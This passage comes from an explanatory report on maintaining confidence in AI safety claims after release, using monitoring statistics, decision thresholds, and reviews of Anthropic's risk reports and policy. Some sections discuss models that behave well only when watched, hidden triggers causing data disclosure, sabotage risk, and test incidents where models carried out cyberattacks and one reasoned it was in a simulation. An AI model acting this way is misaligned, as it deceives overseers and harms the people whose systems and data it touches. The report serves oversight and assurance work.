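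The simulator also supplied the position of every cone, which a real car would not have. The method assumes that windows are independent, but at 30 frames a second a window lasts a third of a second, and consecutive frames often show the same cones. Herd and Heinemann leave the correlation between windows to later work and suggest acting only when a drop persists.

Another problem is that the starting opinion's belief of 95.6% is essentially the share of cones that the detector found, not the probability that it meets a requirement. The test results would make it almost certain that the detector meets a requirement to find 90% of cones and almost certain that it fails a requirement to find 98%. The opinion would be the same in both cases, so an assessor shouldn't read this kind of belief as confidence in a claim about a rate.

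### A test that allows continuous checking

An alarm with a small chance of going off by mistake at each check will eventually do so if the company keeps checking. With the weekly threshold of ten failures, an assistant failing at the permitted rate of 2.5% would set off a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 80%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) develops a test that avoids this problem. It raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the rate before deployment by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The lower bound is looser than an ordinary one so that it stays valid however often the company checks it. If the rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an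 alarm is at most a chosen figure, such as 5%. The company can also compare the lower bound with a fixed limit, such as 2.5%, instead of the rate before deployment.

A simplified test for the assistant shows how such a guarantee is possible. A score starts at 1. Each serious failure doubles it, and each conversation without one multiplies it by 0.974. At a failure rate of 2.5%, the score stays the same on average:

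$$0.025\times 2+0.975\times 0.9744\approx 1$$

A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore set the alarm at 20 and check after every conversation, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The two failures and eight successes in the example would raise the score to about 3.2, well below 20.

| Method | Before the ten conversations | After them |
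|---|---|---|
| Bayesian count: confidence in the 2.5% claim | 99.95% | 98.5% |
| Subjective logic: belief | 99.3% | 82% |
| Sequential test started with the ten: score, with an alarm at 20 | 1 | 3.2 |

The figures measure different things, but only the subjective-logic rule treats the two failures as a serious setback. The sequential test would take about 70 conversations on average to raise an alarm if the failure rate had risen to 10%, and a little over 300 if it had risen to 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same pattern for a related method, whose expected delay gets shorter as the increase in harm gets larger.

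Good performance before a change can delay the alarm. Suppose the assistant fails in 1.8% of its first 3,000 graded conversations and then in 5% of later ones. The average since deployment takes another 840 conversations to pass 2.5%, and the lower bound takes longer. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms then become possible again, but the company can make them rare. If each weekly test has at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until a false alarm is at least 200 weeks.

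Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images to see which changes hurt a classifier. Shifting handwritten digits to one side looked harmless to a person but was the only distortion that consistently caused alarms. With photographs, only the heaviest artificial fog consistently did. So visible changes that did little damage did not set off the test. But the tolerances were 5% and 10%, both larger than the assistant's entire permitted failure rate, so the results don't show how quickly the test would detect a rise from 1.8% to 3%.

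The test also requires correct labels, which may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements the experts' grades with automated labels, and its limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the automated labels are.

The absence of an alarm doesn't support the claim, because the test may have too little data. To restore confidence, the company can run a similar test in the other direction, with a score that rises when conversations go well. If each conversation without a serious failure multiplies the score by 0.99/0.975 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4, the score reaches 20 after 197 clean conversations. Each failure adds about 60 clean conversations to that total. A fixed test would need only 119 clean conversations, but the company would have to choose its length in advance, whereas it can stop the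 sequential test whenever the score reaches 20.

### Learning from failed safeguards

Serious accidents may be too rare to count, but the safeguards that prevent them may fail more often. Denney and Pai use these failures to update the estimated risk of an accident. They start with a diagram of the events that could lead to an accident and the safeguards that should stop them, and give each a probability. They then update these probabilities with data from operation and use the diagram to work out how the changes affect the risk of an accident.

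For the self-steering aircraft, one barrier switches off the camera-based steering when it can no longer be trusted. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. If operators then delay the switch-off to move traffic faster, and the barrier fails in four of the next ten operations, the combined record is 30 successes and 12 failures, a success rate of 71%. The four failures also imply that the runway markings were obscured more often than expected, which raises the estimated frequency of that event from 5% to 6.7%.

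Together, these changes raise the estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49. Both figures fall in the same official risk category, so the category does not show the increase. If operators also delay emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, which exceeds the approved level even though no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai recommend plotting the ratio over time as a sign of practical drift. They also advise operators to keep counting violations of the original requirement after they relax it, because otherwise those failures would disappear from the record.

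The figures are illustrative and rest on little evidence. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten, so the four failures could easily be chance. Denney and Pai's software also carries only the average of each probability through the diagram, so the ratio of 1.49 has no margin of error, though they plan to add one.

The same approach could track harm from the assistant. A customer might lose money only if the assistant gives bad advice, the customer doesn't question it, and nobody notices before the refund deadline. If the human team starts taking longer to read escalations, the company can estimate the increased risk of loss before any customer loses money. It would have to know how these events are related, though, because a confusing new policy might cause both bad advice and a backlog of escalations.

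### Counting only cases that could have failed

A success is evidence only if the system could have failed and somebody would have recognised the failure. In the cone simulation, a frame without cones counted as a success, so confidence in the car's ability to detect cones could rise during an hour of driving on an empty road.

Denney and Pai's example has a similar weakness. They count the six operations without a failed switch-off as successes, but assume that the markings were obscured only four times. If the steering needed to be switched off only on those four occasions, the barrier failed every time it was needed. Without the six successes, the estimate would be 24 successes in 36, or 67% instead of 71%.

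If the assistant passes a dispute to a human, the escalation may be an acceptable ending, but nobody learns whether the assistant would have given the right advice. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a monitor that makes a car brake. A safe stop doesn't show that braking was necessary, because the braking changed what happened next. Engineers have to estimate what would have happened without braking, and that estimate depends on their model of the traffic.

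Suppose an update makes the assistant escalate more often. Before the update, it handled all 200 contract disputes in a sample and failed in 18. It now escalates 150 of them and handles the 50 easiest without a serious failure. The claim about serious failures may have become true, provided that a human reads each escalation promptly. But the results don't support a claim that the assistant has become better at contract disputes. If the company later reduces escalations to save money, it can't rely on these results.

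### Monitors that miss failures

Companies rarely have experts grade every conversation, so they may rely on a monitor that detects only some failures. If it catches a share c of them and the true failure rate is x, the chance of n conversations without an alarm is

$$(1-cx)^n\approx(1-x)^{cn}$$

when failures are rare. A monitor that catches half of failures therefore halves the effective sample. If it stays silent through 300 conversations, they count as about 150 audited ones. Confidence in the 2.5% claim is then about 98% instead of 99.95%.

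The company has to measure the monitor's catch rate. It could plant 50 known failures in a test and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 25, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 38%. At that rate, 300 conversations without an alarm would provide only about as much evidence as 114 checked by a perfect monitor. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones. If engineers invent obvious mistakes, the monitor will look better than it is.

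A single catch rate can mislead when the monitor detects one kind of failure well and another poorly. Suppose the program that checks refund confirmations against account records catches every false confirmation but no bad advice. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, it catches half of all failures. The absence of alerts is then excellent evidence that no confirmation was false, but it is no evidence about the advice. If an update makes bad advice more common, the overall catch rate falls even though the monitor hasn't changed.

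Imperfect detection becomes more expensive as the claim becomes stricter. To support a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, the company needs n clean cases, where

$$(1-10^{-6})^n\le 0.05$$

This gives about 3 million cases, or 6 million with a monitor that catches half of failures. Experts grading 200 conversations a week would take about 288 years to check 3 million. A company with enough customers could use an automated monitor to check that many in days, but it would then have to establish how often the monitor catches failures that the company has almost never seen.

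Bloomfield and Rushby give a more extreme example from aviation, where testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Even with 1,000 aircraft systems running at once, it would take more than a century. Assessors approve such systems because the development process also gives them strong prior confidence that the systems contain few or no critical faults. Failure-free operation can then add to that confidence.

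This reasoning is less useful for an assistant that changes every few weeks, because each update may reduce how much the earlier cases count. The prior belief also needs a basis, and knowing how a language model was trained does not justify the kind of confidence that engineers can have in a small, carefully checked program. Denney and Pai suggest that a relative measure such as the risk ratio avoids some of these concerns. A company can sometimes show that risk has doubled even if it cannot show how high the risk was originally.

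### Which evidence restores the most

The table ranks run-time evidence by how much confidence it can restore in a claim about the current failure rate.

| Evidence | What it can restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audited failure-free use | Confidence in the failure rate for current customers and the current version | Rare kinds of request may be missing |
| Fresh tests in the new conditions | Confidence before customers are exposed, and for rare requests that testers can create | The test mix may differ from real use |
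| Incident review | Confidence that the company has removed a particular cause | It doesn't reveal how many failures went unreported |
| User reports | A little confidence, if customers would notice and report most failures | Customers may not know that advice was wrong |
| Silence from a monitor | As much as its measured catch rate justifies, which may be none | It looks the same when the monitor is broken |

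Audited use comes first because it includes real requests, the deployed version and a direct check for failures. The experts have to choose conversations at random, though. If they audit only those that customers rated highly, a clean record is much less informative.

Fresh tests can be more valuable than random audits when a change is recent or the important cases are rare. After the takeover, for example, testers could create 500 disputes about the rival's contracts in a week, while random audits might take months to find that many. Tests are also better when a failure would do serious harm, because the company can find it before a customer does.

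An incident review rarely provides enough evidence to estimate a failure rate, but it can settle a specific doubt. Suppose a company's assistant gave two customers wrong refund advice because an old policy stayed in its search index. If the company removes the document, adds a check for outdated policies and confirms that the assistant now answers both questions correctly, it has reason to think that this cause is gone. But it should keep the two failures in its count unless it also tests whether the repair caused new ones.

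User reports are much better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. If only one in 20 customers who receive bad advice complains, 300 conversations without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 15 audited conversations in which no bad advice was found. With a uniform prior, that leaves confidence in the 2.5% claim at roughly a third. But a few confirmed complaints may be enough to expose a new problem.

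A silent monitor comes last because it may be broken without anyone knowing. According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, and it changed an earlier risk assessment as a result. During that time, a lack of alerts from the affected part of the classifier would have provided no reassurance. A company can guard against this by regularly sending the monitor known failures and treating any it misses as an incident.

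Which kind of evidence is strongest depends on the claim. A random audit is poor evidence about a hazard that arises once a year, but a user report might be good evidence if the hazard would be impossible to miss.

### A conclusion that later evidence supported

Evidence gathered after release has changed at least one prominent judgement about AI risk. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of independent work, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software.

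METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious weaknesses in that evidence. The lowest answer employees could choose was a probability below 50%, which covers everything from almost impossible to nearly even odds. Five employees initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought such follow-ups could encourage people to report less risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their own work.

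METR wrote in May 2026 that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original evidence alone. But by then METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of research. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but still called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

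The absence of reports that the model had automated research was more informative than an absence of complaints about billing advice would be, because a customer who receives plausible but wrong advice may never discover the error. Many people were trying to automate research with the model, and a success would have been valuable and hard to miss. If the claim had been false, somebody would probably have announced a success, although a company or government might have kept it secret. METR's own tests added evidence that didn't depend on anyone coming forward.

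The later evidence supported the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it couldn't show that the original argument had been good enough to justify release. Some of it existed only because the public was already using the model, so if the conclusion had been wrong, the company might have learned this from the harm itself. METR explicitly excluded Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview from the conclusion. It also remained uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough, because a model that did all the experiments while humans chose the direction might still speed up AI progress dangerously.

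METR's review also had limits. It relied partly on information that Anthropic hadn't published, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it requested no redactions.

### Rare triggers and behaviour under observation

Good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence against a failure that needs an unusual trigger. Suppose one in 10 million conversations contains a combination of words that makes the assistant disclose private data. After 3 million conversations, there is still a 74% chance that the combination has never occurred. The clean record correctly shows that such disclosures have been rare, but somebody who searches for the trigger could still find it.

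A long record can make people stop looking for such faults. Diemert describes the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Those years were evidence about ordinary flights, but people still needed to examine how the aircraft might fail.

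A model may behave well only when it detects that people are watching, or when misbehaviour would gain it nothing. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model would misuse access to a company's payment system if it believed nobody would notice. The model then handles a million ordinary billing questions correctly. The assessor would expect this whether or not the model had that tendency, so Bayes' rule leaves the estimate at 5%. More billing questions wouldn't help, because they never put the model in a situation where it believes it could misuse the payment system unnoticed.

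Tests that recreate the situation may not help either if the model can distinguish them from real use. Randomly auditing real conversations after they end avoids part of this problem, because the model can't predict which ones experts will read. But the model may have learned that audits happen, and a random sample is unlikely to include a rare opportunity for serious harm.

To learn more about such a tendency, the company needs evidence that would look different if the model had that tendency. Realistic tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests could provide this, as could a reliable way to read its internal state. Someone would first have to show that these methods can detect the behaviour. Until then, the company can make the claim depend less on how the model behaves. For example, if the assistant has no access to the payment system, it can't misuse it, whether or not anyone is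 watching.

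## Setting rules for review, restriction and renewal

When confidence in a claim falls, a company can investigate, narrow what the system does, roll back to an earlier version or withdraw it. The company should decide before release which findings lead to which response, because after release the people making the choice have a reason to defend the product and can explain away almost any single week of bad results.

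The right response depends on the cause. Narrowing the assistant's permitted uses works when failures are concentrated in a few of them. The customer-support assistant fails in 9% of contract disputes but only 1% of simple ones, so passing contract disputes to staff would cut its failure rate to 1%. Rolling back helps only if the new version caused the problem and the supplier still offers the old one. It doesn't address a change in customers, and it can do harm if it also restores an old refund policy to the document index. Withdrawal suits cases where nobody knows which uses are still safe, or where one more failure would be intolerable.

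### Choosing the thresholds

A threshold can follow from what each mistake would cost. Suppose that handing contract disputes to staff costs $8,000 a week, and would save customers $32,000 a week if the 2.5% claim is false. If c is confidence in the claim, narrowing is worthwhile when

$$(1-c)\times 32{,}000 > 8{,}000$$

which means when confidence drops below 75%. An investigation costs much less, so it can start earlier, perhaps at 95%. The dollar figures are invented, and a real company would know the first much better than the second. Customers also bear most of the second cost, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait too long.

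The rule must also name the scoring method. In the earlier example, two failures in ten conversations left the Bayesian count at 98.5% and the subjective-logic rule at 82%. A rule to investigate below 90% would therefore start an investigation only under subjective logic. A Baconian score needs a different kind of rule, such as suspending the claim if any doubt on a list reopens.

The rule also has to distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. If confidence is 60% because the supplier has replaced the model, staff can approve the assistant's answers during the week or two that new tests take. But if the cause is that experts keep finding wrong advice, the assistant needs repair, and more testing would only delay it.

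### How much evidence a decision needs

Suppose the company restricts the assistant whenever experts find at least ten serious failures in a weekly sample of 200, and lifts the restriction after a week with fewer. If the true failure rate is 5%, the next week's sample has a 45% chance of containing fewer than ten failures, so the company would keep restoring a bad assistant and restricting it again.

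A minimum evidence window prevents this. The weekly alarm starts an investigation in which experts grade 800 fresh conversations. The company narrows the assistant's use only if they find 30 or more serious failures. The 200 conversations that raised the alarm don't count towards the 800, because they were singled out for looking bad.

| True failure rate | Chance of 10 or more in 200 | Chance of 30 or more in 800 |
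|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 2.5% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 55% | 96% |

If the assistant has not changed, these rules would trigger an unnecessary investigation about once in five years, and almost never an unnecessary restriction. If the 800 conversations contain between 13 and 29 failures, they neither contradict the claim nor support it on their own, so the assistant can stay in use only because of the earlier evidence.

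Lifting a restriction should take more evidence than imposing one, since the company now has a specific reason to doubt the assistant. The company could again require the original standard, an upper confidence bound below 2.5% on the rate of serious failures. With 4,000 graded answers, that allows at most 83 serious failures. A repaired assistant with a true failure rate of 1.8% would pass about 91% of the time, and one with a rate of 2.5% would pass less than 5% of the time.

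Once staff handle the contract disputes, ordinary audits no longer show how well the assistant would handle them, so the restriction keeps the company from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. The company can instead have the assistant draft answers to those disputes without sending them, and have experts grade the drafts. The 4,000 answers then have to include contract disputes in the proportion the claim assumes.

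### A decision table for the assistant

The numbers below are illustrative, but a real table should be as definite.

| Finding | Evidence needed to act | Response | What ends the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more serious failures in a weekly sample of 200 | One week | Investigate: grade 800 fresh conversations | Fewer than 30 failures in the 800 |
| 30 or more serious failures in the 800 | The 800 conversations | Narrow: staff take contract disputes, or all disputes if the failures don't cluster | A repair, then at most 83 failures in 4,000 graded answers |
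| Contract disputes exceed 12% of the total | Four weeks of complete logs | Narrow: staff take the excess | Four weeks below 12%, or tests that support a higher limit |
| Somebody changes part of release 12 | One confirmed change | Roll back; if that is impossible, staff approve every answer | The new version passes its own assessment |
| Escalated cases wait more than a working day | Two days running | Narrow: close the assistant whenever nobody is reading escalations | The backlog clears |
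| The assistant discloses another customer's account | One confirmed case | Withdraw | The company removes the cause and a security reviewer outside the product team agrees |
| A monitor misses a planted failure | One miss | Investigate, and disregard the monitor's silence since its last successful check | The monitor catches a full new set |
| Six months pass without renewal | The date | Staff approve every answer | Renewal |

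Several rows have no waiting period, because a confirmed disclosure or a changed file is not a noisy estimate.

The response to contract disputes shows that a company can sometimes repair a broken assumption without repeating any tests. If staff take enough of these disputes to keep them at 12% of the assistant's work, the old tests again support its use on that mix. This works only while the disputes stay as hard as they were.

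### Renewal by date and by event

The rule in the last row needs no trigger, so it is the only one that works when nobody has noticed anything. A shorter period leaves less time to collect evidence, though it might seem safer. The next table assumes that experts grade 200 conversations a week, the assistant's failure rate is still 1.8%, and each renewal relies only on audits done since the previous renewal.

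| Renewal period | Conversations graded | Most failures allowed | Chance that the assistant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 800 | 12 | 32% |
| Three months | 2,600 | 51 | 76% |
| Six months | 5,200 | 111 | 97% |

With quarterly renewal, an acceptable assistant would fail about one renewal in four, which would tempt the company to relax the standard or repeat the test. To avoid this, the company could pay for more grading. Or it could count older audits at a reduced weight, but the renewal would then depend partly on the evidence it is supposed to check.

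According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped its three-month interval for comprehensive assessments in October 2024 because it had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. The company switched to an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, or after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training.

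Event triggers let a company respond to a replaced model on the same day instead of waiting for a six-month review. But they cover only listed events that someone can detect. Even if 30 failures in 800 conversations trigger an investigation, an assistant whose failure rate creeps up to 3.4% has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching that threshold in any given 800 conversations. Six months of audits would almost certainly reveal the increase and prevent renewal.

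### What developers' rules fix in advance

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, requires reviews both on a schedule and when certain events occur. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It must also track noteworthy departures from the safeguards a report described and report them, usually in the next report.

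Just before a new report appears, the last one may describe models from about seven months earlier. The extra analyses are meant to cover that gap. However, the policy gives numerical dates but no numerical threshold for the triggers, since it doesn't say how to measure "significantly".

The bigger difference from the assistant's table is that Anthropic specifies when it will review the risks again but seldom what it will do about the result. If a risk rating rises by one step, no particular restriction follows. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The policy requires an external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, although the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time.

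In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relates a critic's complaint that version 3 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and chief executive Dario Amodei's reply that the change gave necessary flexibility. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It keeps a few firmer promises, such as delaying development when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The argument about competition is serious, but acting on it makes the policy a weaker commitment device than a table of responses settled in advance.

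Other rules also mix dates with judgement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined capability levels in words and called for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment meant the old one was no longer reasonably applicable. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision replaced those intervals with regular testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is closest to the approach described here. Its signatories state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. They update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the justification, and at least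 every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

Under such rules, an unsupported safety claim can be enough to slow a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it did not have to show that the model had them.

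### Thresholds that move or stop working

A numerical threshold still requires judgement if somebody has to estimate the quantity it applies to. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. The baseline is the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. In August 2026 the company reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after extensive access to non-public data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

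Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered improvements in the models. A trigger tied to such a test can never fire, however capable the next model is. Once models reach the top score on a test, the company should treat it as expired and replace it.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. It explained that a constant overall rate of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. In May it had changed another threshold, the one for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute"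 for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help such actors but concluded that the models don't meet the new threshold.

Both changes may be improvements. According to the policy, the research threshold has proved hard to define, and a company shouldn't keep a bad definition just because it came first. But a reader who sees only the new result can't tell whether the new definition is better or just convenient. A simple safeguard is to report the result under both definitions for at least one cycle, and to apply the stricter one until someone outside the product team approves the change.

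### One rating from "very low" to "low"

The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

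The rating stayed the same through two more capable models. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the document that accompanied Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to read "very low" instead of "low".

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" for the category it calls "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The stated reason, which The Next Web quotes, was recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Senior people had argued on both sides.

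The disclosures concerned Anthropic's own models among others. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that three of them carried out cyberattacks during tests. In one case, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

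That history supports adding a row to any decision table for a failure at another company that uses a similar system. It also shows a weakness in a strict coverage date. The August report covers models as of 15 July, eight days before the search began. The policy allows a report to include later information but does not guarantee that this information will be complete. If Anthropic had kept strictly to the coverage date, it could not have included its stated reason for changing the rating until the next report.

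Raising the rating was reasonable even if every listed argument still looked sound. The incidents were evidence that models can behave in ways their developer did not expect and may not notice for months. A calculation that only combines confidence in the listed claims can leave out such evidence. However, a reader can't compare the February and August arguments claim by claim to find where confidence fell, because the first had four main claims and the second had eight, with strengths given in words such as "somewhat unlikely".

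METR published its assessment of this part of the August report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low. They agreed with the report mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

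The reason for agreeing with a risk conclusion affects how long the agreement lasts. If the risk was low because of good safeguards, the conclusion could still hold for a more capable model as long as the safeguards worked. A conclusion that rests on limited capability weakens with every improvement, so a more capable model is the most important trigger for renewing it. METR's assessment appeared 97 days after the coverage date for the models it concerned. The report covered Model 2, an Anthropic model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but not later models.

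Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions and prompted only minor changes. The review does not assess what Anthropic did next. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such reviews are difficult more generally because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

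### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

The August report also disclosed that an assumption behind another rating had been false since before the first report. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

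A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so they raised no alarms and left no record of what they should have flagged. The scheduled review in February also missed the problem, because the reviewers had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of the risk.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the human users had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises that tested the safeguards. Staff read all 62, along with 30 transcripts chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly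 because most of the conversations were short.

The search is good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but weaker evidence against rare cases. All 30 of the exercise transcripts checked were clean, but at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 34 of the roughly 378 could still be concerning. The search's reliability also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would miss.

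Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for this category from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed. That inference is right even if the gap did no harm, because the discovery gave Anthropic reason to doubt every safeguard it had assumed was working but had not checked.

In a contractor incident on the same platforms, detection took much longer than the initial response. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The company contained the most serious part within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, so a faster response would have made little difference.

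For the billing assistant, the equivalent danger is a new phone app whose conversations bypass the filter that checks for private data. The filter would report no violations in the app, so the dashboard would look normal. Two inexpensive checks would expose the problem. The company can count conversations and filter decisions every day for each route by which customers reach the assistant, and investigate any difference. It can also send a planted violation through each route. The first check would have revealed the contractor gap if the count had included those platforms, since millions of exchanges had no matching classifier record. The company has to build its list of routes from the systems that can reach the model, not from the safety argument, because a route left out of the argument will also be missing from its monitors.
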